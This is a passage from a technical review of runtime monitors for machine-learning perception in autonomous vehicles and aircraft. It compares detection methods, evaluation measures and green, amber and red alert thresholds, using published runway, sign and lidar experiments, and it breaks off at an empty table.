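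Dario and colleagues computed the four numbers for every training image and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the values of each number. They set the limits by cutting off the extremes of each curve, for example at the 1% quantile. In service, the monitor computes the same four numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any number is outside its limits.

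The method needs little computation and responds to many ordinary problems. Camera noise adds edges and entropy, blur removes edges, and fog washes out colour. But four numbers capture very little of what an image shows. A runway with a lorry parked on it has almost the same brightness and saturation as an empty one. The monitor also checks each number separately, so it accepts an image with an unusual combination of values if each value is common on its own.

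*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), describes the same weakness in signal-processing checks generally. An autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild images, is more likely to detect strange content. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large rebuilding error raises the alert. However, the images that are difficult for the autoencoder may not be the ones that are difficult for the monitored network, even if both learned from the same data.

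### A box around the features of correct detections

Dario and colleagues adapted a method from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) for the out-of-model-scope monitor. The method assumes that a network's internal values near the output are similar for inputs of the same class. It records which values occurred when the network was correct and rejects an output when the current values fall outside that record.

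The engineers first run the trained network on labelled training images and collect the values from one late layer for the images it classifies correctly. They sort these values by class and divide each class into clusters of similar values. They then draw the tightest possible box around each cluster by storing the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two neurons. For one class, the first neuron's values ranged from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. These two ranges form a box. If the network predicts this class for a new input that produces the values 0.03 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the prediction because the values are inside the box. If the input produces 0.35 and 0.48, the monitor rejects the prediction, even if these values would fit the box of the other class.

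The check needs only two comparisons per neuron, and it never rejects an image that the engineers used to build the boxes. Without clustering, one large box around two distant groups would include the empty space between them, where the network has not been shown to be correct. Engineers can also enlarge the boxes by a margin, which reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more errors.

In the runway version, the values come from the last layer before the output and belong to a particular detection. The monitor therefore probably cannot check images in which the network finds no runway, because there is no detection whose values it could compare with the boxes.

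### Confidence scores, ensembles and conformal prediction

The cheapest out-of-model-scope monitor uses the confidence score that a classifier already produces. The usual score, called softmax, turns the raw outputs z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between raw outputs. If a sign classifier gives three classes the raw outputs 8, 5 and 1, the first class gets a score of about 95%. An advertising board might produce 2, −1 and −5, meaning no class fits well, but the first class again gets 95%. The energy score, an alternative, uses log Σ exp(zⱼ), which is about 8 for the sign and 2 for the board, so it reflects the overall size of the outputs, which softmax discards. According to Ferreira and colleagues, monitors based on output scores have shown promise in detecting unfamiliar or corrupted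 images but do worse at detecting the model's errors.

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image, and disagreement between their outputs serves as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it repeatedly with different internal units switched off at random. Both need several passes per image, which a small computer may not be able to finish in the 33 milliseconds available. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, which a check for disagreement would miss.

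Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among the uncertainty-based methods, gives a set of answers instead of a single one. Engineers set aside n labelled images that the model has not trained on. For each image, they calculate how badly the true class fitted, for instance as 1 minus its softmax score. They choose a tolerated miss rate α and sort the n values in ascending order. The threshold q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In service, the set contains every class whose value is at most q.

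With 999 images and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest value. If that value is 0.92, the set includes every class with a softmax score of at least 8%. A blurred sign that scores 85% for "30" and 12% for "50" produces the set {30, 50}, and the vehicle can keep to the lower limit.

For any model, the true class is in the set at least 99% of the time, provided the new images come from the same conditions as the 999. If the vehicle accepts an output only when the set has exactly one member, the guarantee also limits accepted errors to 1% of all cases. It does not limit how many correct outputs the vehicle rejects.

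The condition about the images is hard to meet, because distribution shift breaks it. The 99% is also an average over all signs. If 2% of signs appear in fog, the sets could contain the true class 99.6% of the time in clear air and only 70% in fog, and the guarantee would still hold.

### Comparing separate sensors

A vehicle can also compare two channels that observe the same scene in different ways. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built such a comparison into a dependability cage, their term for a set of monitors around an automated driving system. One network detects objects with a camera and another with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

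The monitor calculates a region around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and size, and ignores objects outside it. Inside the region, it compares the class, distance, width and height of each object in the two lists. If an object in one list has no match in the other within set tolerances, the monitor reports an inconsistency. It also discards detections older than a time limit, because the two sensors work at different rates.

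Aslam and colleagues tested this on a stationary model car in three laboratory scenes. In one, only the lidar channel detected a wooden dummy inside the region, and the monitor reported the inconsistency. It correctly reported no problem when the dummy stood outside the region, and when both channels detected a traffic light inside it. These tests show that the logic works, but they don't measure how often the monitor would be wrong on a road.

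A more basic limit is that the monitor raises no alert when both channels miss a pedestrian, because it treats two empty lists as consistent. The protection depends on the channels failing separately, but in the laboratory both used the same type of detection network, and the lidar camera supplied the distance measurements.

Ferreira and colleagues find comparisons with a second sensor powerful where the task involves geometry, such as locating an object, but unsuitable for pure classification. Lidar can confirm that a sign-shaped plate stands beside the road, but simple distance measurements do not show whether the number on it is 30 or 50. A map is more useful for checking the number, although it may be out of date.

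### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to all these methods. In the simple form that Dario and colleagues use, the calculation needs n labelled test cases. As before, e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let m(x) be 1 if the monitor rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it. Then:

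safety gain = (1/n) Σ e(x) · m(x)

residual hazard = (1/n) Σ e(x) · (1 − m(x))

availability cost = (1/n) Σ (1 − e(x)) · m(x)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of outputs the monitor rejects.

Suppose a sign classifier misreads one image in 200, and a monitor catches 80% of the errors while rejecting 5% of the correct outputs. The safety gain is 0.004, the residual hazard 0.001 and the availability cost about 0.050. The monitor raises roughly 12 false alarms for every error it catches. If the developers improve the classifier and leave the monitor as it is, a larger proportion of the monitor's alarms will be false, because there are fewer errors to catch.

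The simple form treats all errors as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 speed-limit sign as 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. Their general form therefore scores the consequences for the system. Safety gain is the average improvement in a safety score when the monitor is present. Residual hazard is the remaining gap between that score and the score with a perfect model. Availability cost is the loss in a separate score for completing the task.

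The choice of scoring method can reverse the conclusion about whether a monitor works well. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with various image faults and scored the monitor both ways.

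| Basis of the score | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When tested on individual images, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. In simulated driving, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving time by 80%. The simulation exaggerates this loss because the car never set off again after an emergency stop. Still, a few false alarms are enough to make a system useless if the response to an alert is drastic.

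Rejection can even reduce safety. The same researchers tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings. If the monitor rejects a good landing zone, the drone may have to use a worse one or come down by parachute where it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they scored its decisions on landing zones, but only 0.108 when they scored the safety of the zone finally chosen.

### The runway-detection experiment

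Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on the same images with the same measures and published the results in April 2026. The training images were synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. Of the 12,212 images, the researchers kept the 7,868 (64%) that were inside the landing cone. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways to train a small detection network, YOLOv5-n, and 1,458 images of five other runways to validate it.

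The nominal test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. A placement was accurate enough if the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of these images. Its reported recall, the share of runways it found, was 0.781. If each image had one runway, that would mean it was wrong on at least 21.9% of them. The difference is unexplained but too small to change the comparison. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

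| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
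| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105 and reduced availability by 0.311. They rejected 41% of all images to do this, and rejecting the same share at random would still have cut the residual hazard to about 0.120. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted.

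Only the box monitor did much better than chance. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so random rejection would score 20% in the last column. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors scored 22% and 21%. The network worked almost as well outside the landing cone as inside it, so a rejection by the ODD monitor is weak evidence that the network is wrong. The monitor is still useful for keeping the aircraft in conditions for which there is evidence of safety.

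Dario and colleagues see the combined result as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because the joint safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, but this seems too generous. The separate gains add up to 0.127. If the monitors had caught the same shares of errors independently of one another, their joint gain would have been about 0.102, and the actual figure was 0.097. The monitors did not all catch the same errors, but these totals give no sign that each specialised in a different threat.

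The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and more sophisticated ones may perform better. They conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows seven of the 15 cases.

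| Corruption | Errors without monitor | Out-of-distribution: residual hazard | Out-of-distribution: availability cost | Out-of-model-scope: residual hazard | Out-of-model-scope: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, light | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Fog, heavy | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 0.327 | 0.116 |
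| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Noise, light | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Noise, heavy | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

The out-of-distribution monitor removed more than half of the hazard in 11 of the 15 cases. In six of them the residual hazard was zero, but only because the monitor rejected all or almost all images. This is right under heavy noise, because the network was wrong on 82% of the images. Under light noise, however, the monitor also rejected practically all of the 68% of images that the network got right.

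The monitor also failed in some cases without any sign of trouble. Under medium frosted blur, the network's error rate almost doubled, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as on the undamaged set. Apparently this kind of blur barely changes the four numbers. The monitor also missed most of the errors under light frosted blur, light defocus blur and light fog.

The box monitor rejected fewer images and caught few of the errors. Under medium noise, the network was wrong on three in five images, but only one in five of the images the monitor rejected was an error, so the monitor did worse than random rejection. This is probably because the network often found no runway in noisy images, which left the monitor nothing to check. During an approach, a missing detection is itself suspicious, and a simple rule could catch it.

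Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. This is reasonable for a runway camera meant to work only in clear daylight. But a car in a foggy valley may record such images every morning, so its manufacturer would need a monitor that separates harmless fog from dangerous fog.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that unfamiliar input is a poor proxy for model error. Its first objection is that "out of distribution" is hard to define. As test images were brightened in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but these figures don't show where the images stop belonging to the training distribution. Whoever builds the test set has to decide, and a monitor's score depends on that decision.

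Even if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs were clear, a model could still be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one, as noted earlier. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity therefore reduces availability by rejecting inputs the model would have handled correctly, and by design it lets through every error on a familiar input.

To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They knew which images came from the unfamiliar sets, so they rejected all of these and accepted the rest. They tried this on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two networks each. The unfamiliar images showed new classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. New classes should suit such a detector best, because the network cannot be right about them, but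 the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests. With the other two types, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

Detectors could catch a much smaller share of errors in real operation than in these tests, because unfamiliar inputs are usually rarer in operation. Suppose a network misreads 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. If half of the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 95% of the errors. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches 17%.

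They propose instead judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs, which is easy to check on labelled test data. When they compared six published monitors this way, the ranking differed from the one based on detecting unfamiliar images. The same reasoning applies to building a monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the internal values for such images tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Leaving out misclassified images slightly raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

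Filtering unfamiliar input is still useful. Rejecting an image is always right if it shows a class that the network does not know. A filter that uses only the image also keeps working when the network's own signals become unreliable, as the results under heavy noise show. And the safety case contains no evidence that the output is correct when an input differs from the tested data, although it may well be correct. According to Torens and colleagues, the European aviation agency asks in its guidance for supervision of both the ODD and out-of-distribution inputs. A developer can follow this guidance and separately measure how many errors the filter catches.

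### How general the trade-off is

The runway results come from one small network, one set of synthetic images and three simple monitors, but the pattern is common. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark, published by some of them, in which most monitors based on out-of-distribution detection produced many false alarms and missed many errors when judged by the model's actual mistakes. Several methods did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. The survey finds that researchers test in such different ways, with such conflicting results, that nobody can yet say which methods work best. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses the comparison problem by evaluating a driving monitor with the same three measures, and it counts needless interventions as a loss of availability.

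Results are more encouraging where independent measurements exist. The survey describes how Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors on a simulated taxiing aircraft, using several sensors, conventional image processing and a check for unfamiliar images. In their tests, the monitors prevented every case in which the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. Constantly stopping the aircraft would also achieve this, so the result needs to be reported with how much the monitors reduced the aircraft's availability.

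Most monitors produce a score, and a stricter threshold catches more errors only by rejecting more correct outputs. An amber band between acceptance and rejection can allow a milder response to doubtful scores, but it cannot make the score better at distinguishing correct outputs from errors. That requires a better signal, such as one from a second sensor with different weaknesses.

How much availability a system can give up depends on what it does after a rejection. A car that takes about 170 images of a speed sign can discard a third of them and still read the sign, as long as the rejected images are not all of the same sign. If an emergency brake acted on a single alert, the same rejection rate would stop the car within a fraction of a second.

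## Setting the green, amber and red levels

A monitor produces a score, and green, amber and red are ranges of that score. It is better to set the limits of these ranges by working out how many errors the whole system can tolerate. A quicker method uses only the scores, for instance by making the most unusual 1% of scores in the test data red and the next 4% amber. But unusual scores are not necessarily dangerous, and on that data a very good classifier would get exactly as many red alerts as a very bad one.

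### From stopping distance to a threshold

A vehicle can absorb more errors if its camera gets more chances to see an object. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) counts these chances as

k = ⌊r · f / v⌋

Here r is the distance over which a detection still comes in time, f is the number of readings per second, v is the speed, and the brackets mean rounding down.

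The airport-sign system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows where r comes from. It warns pilots taxiing towards a no-entry sign at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and it has to work from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to detect the sign. The design uses 12 images in this time, so the camera must supply about ten a second.

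The tolerable failure rate comes from the hazard analysis, which rates a lost warning as minor because the pilot should see the sign anyway. The analysis allows missed signs to cause four lost warnings in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two such signs, so the component may miss about one sign in 5,000.

Suppose that the software confirms a sign when at least half of the images show it, and that the network misses the sign in a share p of images, independently each time. It then misses the sign altogether if at least seven of the 12 images fail:

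P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ʲ, for j = 7 to 12

This stays below one in 5,000 as long as p is no more than about 12%, so green should end there.

An amber band is possible only if the aircraft can compensate for a worse network. At 20 knots, reaction and braking take only 40 metres. That leaves 45 metres, enough for 44 images, and under the same confirmation rule the network can miss about 26% of them without exceeding the tolerable failure rate. Amber could therefore run from 12% to 26%, with a taxi speed limit of 20 knots. Above 26%, the system would turn red and warn the pilot not to rely on it. The confirmation rule and the lower speed are invented, but both limits follow from speed, braking, reaction time and the tolerable failure rate.

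Both limits are too generous if the missed images cluster on the same signs, as in the earlier speed-sign example.

Other systems tolerate different amounts of error. In *The missing link* (2021), a car tracks a stopped vehicle and drops the track only after nine consecutive misses. It takes at least 14 misses for the interruption of braking to become hazardous, so a red alert after a single miss would make little sense. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an emergency brake that must recognise a pedestrian once the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away. Its developers checked this four-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds.

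Slowing down can also reduce the area that the monitor needs to check. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier comparison of camera and lidar detections and takes its tolerances from the hazard analysis. Its design checks a larger zone around the car in full autonomy than in restricted modes, such as one with a lower top speed, although the tests did not use this distinction.

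### The York sign classifier

To estimate the band without ground truth, Vardal and colleagues at the University of York trained a second network to work alongside their classifier of speed-limit signs. Their method has seven steps:

1. They chose two disturbances, haze and blur, and wrote a formula for each. Haze mixes every pixel x with a fog colour C, so that x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where ε is the strength from 0 to 1. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.
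2. They applied both disturbances at five strengths, including zero, to 4,110 images. The 25 combinations gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total. After looking at the results, they capped haze at 0.8 and blur at 0.6 to keep the images realistic.
3. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each dataset. On the undamaged images it was 98%.
4. They labelled each dataset with a colour. Accuracy of at least 70% meant green, 40% to 70% amber and less than 40% red, with the responses described earlier. This gave 15 green datasets, seven amber and three red.
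5. They gave each image the colour of its dataset and put 82,200 images in the training set and 20,550 in the test set.
6. They trained the second network to predict the colour from the image.
7. They tested it, and it chose the right colour for 92% of the images.

The speed limit at amber has the same purpose as the slower taxiing above, since it gives the vehicle more images of each sign. The method also catches cases that separate limits for haze and blur would miss, because a little of each can be harmless alone but harmful together. The monitor does not need to distinguish fog from a greasy lens.

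The 92% score is less impressive than it looks. Answering "green" every time would score 60%, because 15 of the 25 datasets were green. Each photograph appears 25 times, and the researchers split the images at random, so almost every photograph in the test set has damaged copies of itself in the training set. The training and test sets also used the same strengths of haze and blur. The test therefore provides little evidence of performance on new signs, or on strengths of haze and blur between those tested.

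The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the haze and blur were synthetic and covered each image evenly. Another limitation is that each label applies to a whole dataset. If the classifier classifies 75% of a dataset correctly, every image in it is labelled green, including the quarter it misclassifies. Green therefore means that the classifier is usually right about images this degraded, not that it classified a particular image correctly.

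The 70% and 40% thresholds are illustrative. Vardal and colleagues say real thresholds should come from the system's safety analysis, and they use 90% and 20% in another example. A car that misreads 30% of images could drive normally only if it combined many images of each sign.

They left more realistic tests to later work, and the seven steps still appear not to have been tested in real fog or rain. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses better synthetic data. It adds nine disturbances, including rain, darkness, dirt and a steamed-up lens, to images from the same German collection, in combinations taken from historical weather records and real street locations. The York method could use such data without changing its steps.

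### How often a red alert is right

Three of York's 25 datasets (12%) were red. A car that spent 12% of its time in such conditions would hardly be usable. Red conditions should be rarer in service, so a larger share of red alerts would be false even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

In an invented case, 9,000 of 10,000 images are truly green, 800 are amber and 200 are red. The monitor is right 92% of the time for each colour and splits its errors evenly between the other two.

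| True condition | Monitor: green | Monitor: amber | Monitor: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 8,280 | 360 | 360 | 9,000 |
| Amber | 32 | 736 | 32 | 800 |
| Red | 8 | 8 | 184 | 200 |
| All images | 8,320 | 1,104 | 576 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises 576 red alerts, and only 184 of them (32%) are correct. With York's mix of green, amber and red images, 76% of the same monitor's red alerts would be correct. Its green ratings remain reliable, because only eight of the 8,320 images it rates green are truly red.

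The even split of errors strongly affects the share of red alerts that are correct. A monitor like York's probably confuses neighbouring colours more often than it confuses green with red. If it mislabelled green images only as amber, it would raise 216 red alerts, and 85% would be correct. Overall accuracy is 92% in both cases, so a developer has to publish the full confusion matrix before anyone can judge the red level.

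Measured figures vary in the same way. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), a monitor on a German road-sign classifier raised an alert for 4.6% of images, and the classifier had misclassified 55% of those. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests an alarm for a driving model that plans a path and explains it in words. With mild camera noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of unsafe events and went off in 4.1% of safe cases. If one case in 100 were unsafe, only about 16% of these alarms would signal a real unsafe event. The alarm also has to compare each image with an undamaged copy, which no car has.

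Monitoring is harder in real driving. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested monitors for a network that detects road users with lidar, using recordings from 150 drives. A frame (one lidar scan) counted as an error if the network missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, as it did in 15% of frames. The best monitor gave a randomly chosen error frame a higher score than a randomly chosen good frame 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

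The paper does not use colours, but its published rates show what green, amber and red levels would look like. For example, the red threshold could be set to catch half of the error frames and the amber threshold to catch 95%.

| Alert level | Share of all frames | Share of these frames with a missed road user |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 4% |
| Amber | 51% | 13% |
| Red | 28% | 27% |

The colours are informative, since errors are about seven times as common at red as at green. But the car would be at green only a fifth of the time, and nearly three quarters of the red frames would contain no miss. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one signal among several.

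### Persistence and hysteresis

A persistence rule suppresses an alert until it has repeated. In the invented example, 4% of green images produce a false red. At 30 images a second, that makes 4,320 false reds in an hour of good conditions. If errors in successive images are independent, requiring three reds in a row cuts the probability of a false alert to 0.04³, or 0.0064%, which is about seven an hour.

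If a false red is instead followed by another 90% of the time, the probability of three in a row is 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 3.2%, and about 3,500 images an hour still meet the rule.

The second case is closer to what happens in a car, because a dirty lens misleads the monitor in one image after another. Groß and colleagues state that wrong outputs over time usually depend on one another, and they show how this affects software that combines the uncertainty of several images. If three images that give the same class have estimated error probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20%, multiplying them gives 0.1%, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest gives 5%, but tends to pick an overconfident estimate. Taking the highest gives 20%, which may be so cautious that the extra images bring no benefit.

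Their own method learns the error probability from the whole series. It uses the number of images so far, how many of them agree with the current answer, how many different answers have occurred and how certain the agreeing ones were. It resets when the vehicle reaches a new sign. On their sign images, combining successive outputs made the classifier more accurate, and the learned method improved the uncertainty estimates. On the lidar recordings, using four frames instead of one in the monitor raised the ranking score only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704.

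Rules that require an unbroken run of errors have another weakness, which is that a single good image resets the count. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) therefore treats a false object as persistent if it appears in 10 of 15 frames. The camera took 30 frames a second, so 15 frames cover the half second that the researchers estimated a vehicle has to react.

Requiring red to persist delays the response. At 30 images a second, three reds take 67 milliseconds longer than one, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre. Ten reds take at least 0.3 seconds longer, or about four metres. The taxiing aircraft gets only ten images a second, so waiting for three reds uses up three of the 19 metres it has for detecting the sign. The designer has to subtract this distance from r before calculating the thresholds.

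Hysteresis means that the condition for returning to green is stricter than the condition for staying in it. If the estimated accuracy moves between 71% and 69% several times a minute, a car with a single limit at 70% keeps changing its top speed. With hysteresis, the car might leave green below 70% and return only after ten seconds above 75%.

The gap has to come from making the condition for returning to normal driving stricter. If 70% is the lowest accuracy at which normal driving is safe, the team can raise the condition for returning to 75%, but it must not lower the condition for leaving to 65% to get fewer alerts. The gap should be larger than the estimate's fluctuation in steady conditions, which the team can measure from recordings. The gap reduces availability somewhat, because the car stays slow for a while after the fog has cleared. A return from red can also require a person's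 confirmation. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, a remote operator who has taken over has to confirm that the problem is solved before the vehicle gets control back.

### Combining several monitors

A vehicle with monitors for visibility, unfamiliar images and network errors still needs one alert level, which is usually the worst colour shown by any monitor. This suits monitors that check different assumptions, because clear air does not make up for a broken camera. But it produces more false alarms than a single monitor would. If three monitors each show a false red for 4% of good images, independently of each other, the vehicle's alert level will be red for 11.5% of good images.

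Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce this to 0.5%. Voting works when all the monitors are able to detect the same problem. If only the visibility monitor can detect fog, the other two will outvote it whenever there is fog.

Aslam and colleagues use voting among perception models that look for the same objects, a task that suits it. A majority of the models must confirm each object inside the zone around the car. Their test car, however, had only two models, so there was no majority when they disagreed. When the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in a car park, the camera model reported a truck and the lidar model reported no vehicle. The monitor had no way to determine which was right, so it triggered an emergency stop. The researchers demonstrated only single scenes and did not report error rates.

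Both rules also lose detail. Under "worst colour wins", three monitors close to red give the same amber as one that has just left green. A calculated probability can preserve this difference. For example, *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* feeds the sign classifier's output and the p-value of its shift test into one Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities.

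Another approach starts from the assumptions behind the safety argument. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, discusses an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof assumes, among other things, that the detector misses no obstacle, reports none that isn't there, and measures the distance to an obstacle accurately. Requiring all of these assumptions to hold all the time would cause needless alerts, because false detections and distance errors are irrelevant while the vehicle sees no obstacle, and the assumption about missed obstacles no longer matters once it has detected one.

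Such logic needs careful checking, because the paper's formula swaps missed and false detections, contradicting the explanation just before it. A monitor built from the formula would stop checking for missed obstacles when the vehicle detects none.

The next step is to give each assumption a probability and combine the probabilities. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) compares five ways of doing this. If two assumptions hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the more cautious squared product is 0.52. A weighted average, which gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less, is about 0.85. Logistic regression and a Bayesian method learn the combination from recordings in which all monitors ran together.

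The researchers tested the five methods on a simulated car with a weak engine that has to climb a hill, and on a simulated underwater vehicle. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a safe moment gets a higher score than an unsafe one. "Overconfidence" is the largest amount by which the stated probability exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes. A negative value means the stated probability was always below the actual frequency.

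| Method | Car: ranking | Car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single monitor | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian method | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

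Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor did alone. The weighted average is a poor choice for safety, because an assumption that holds can mask one that fails. With equal weights, probabilities of 1.0 and 0.1 average 0.55, while their product is 0.1. The product also lets teams develop their monitors separately, but its theoretical guarantees require the assumptions to be independent once the combined score is known. One blurred sonar image can violate several assumptions about the obstacle detector at once, so monitors for the same component need a joint model.

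With overconfidence of 18 points, a rule that shows green above 90% could admit situations that are safe only 72% of the time. The researchers tried penalising overconfident monitors more heavily. This worked for the product on the underwater vehicle but not on the car, where one monitor's most confident outputs became even less trustworthy. They suggest using such a score as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety, which would make it a reasonable basis for amber but a weak one for green.

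### When a third level is worth having

An amber level is useful if its response is the best choice for some range of risk. Let p be the probability that the component's output is wrong. Suppose the expected loss, which counts harm and inconvenience in the same invented units, is 100p for normal driving, 20 for stopping whatever the value of p, and 2 + 30p for slowing down, which always wastes a little time but makes errors less harmful. Normal driving is then best while p is below about 3%, the amber threshold, and stopping is best above 60%, the red threshold. Slowing down is best in between.

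If slowing down had an expected loss of 15 + 60p, it would never be the best choice. The car should drive normally when p is below 20% and stop when p is above 20%, and adding an amber level would only increase the expected loss. Yatbaz and colleagues apply the same principle to a single threshold, which they say should depend on how bad missed errors are compared with false alarms.

The monitor must also be able to recognise the middle range. In the colours calculated from the lidar recordings, 13% of amber frames contained a missed road user, compared with 15% of all frames, so amber would give the car almost no extra information about whether it had missed one. Vardal and colleagues did not compare their three levels with two, so their study does not show whether amber would have helped.

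Amber can also mean that the monitor cannot classify an output as correct or wrong. Bensalem and colleagues describe a box monitor "in the manner of a traffic light system", with boxes for known errors as well as for correct outputs. Some boxes are uncertain, and the proposed statistical guarantee excludes them. A box can be uncertain because it contains few cases. If all ten cases in a box are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence, whereas 300 correct cases out of 300 lower that limit to 1%. More data can turn this kind of amber green without any change to the network, but that is not true of an amber caused by thick fog. A scheme that uses amber for both should at least log the cause.

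Where the response can vary smoothly, a continuous score may be better than coloured levels. A car could slow gradually as visibility falls, so that its speed is almost the same at 149 metres of visibility as at 151. The engineers would then have to show that the whole range of speeds and visibilities is safe, whereas with a traffic-light scheme they would test three modes and the changes between them. Control can't be handed to a person gradually, so that decision still needs a threshold.

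## Automatic responses to each alert level

When the alert level changes, the machine usually has to respond before a person can. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 60 metres in the three seconds allowed for a pilot's reaction in the airport-sign example. Engineers therefore decide in advance what the machine does automatically at each colour. At green it operates normally. At amber it keeps using the component but restricts its own behaviour. At red it stops relying on the component and hands control to a fallback, which should bring it to a safe state, where the remaining danger is acceptable.

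The table gives invented responses for three systems.

| System | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
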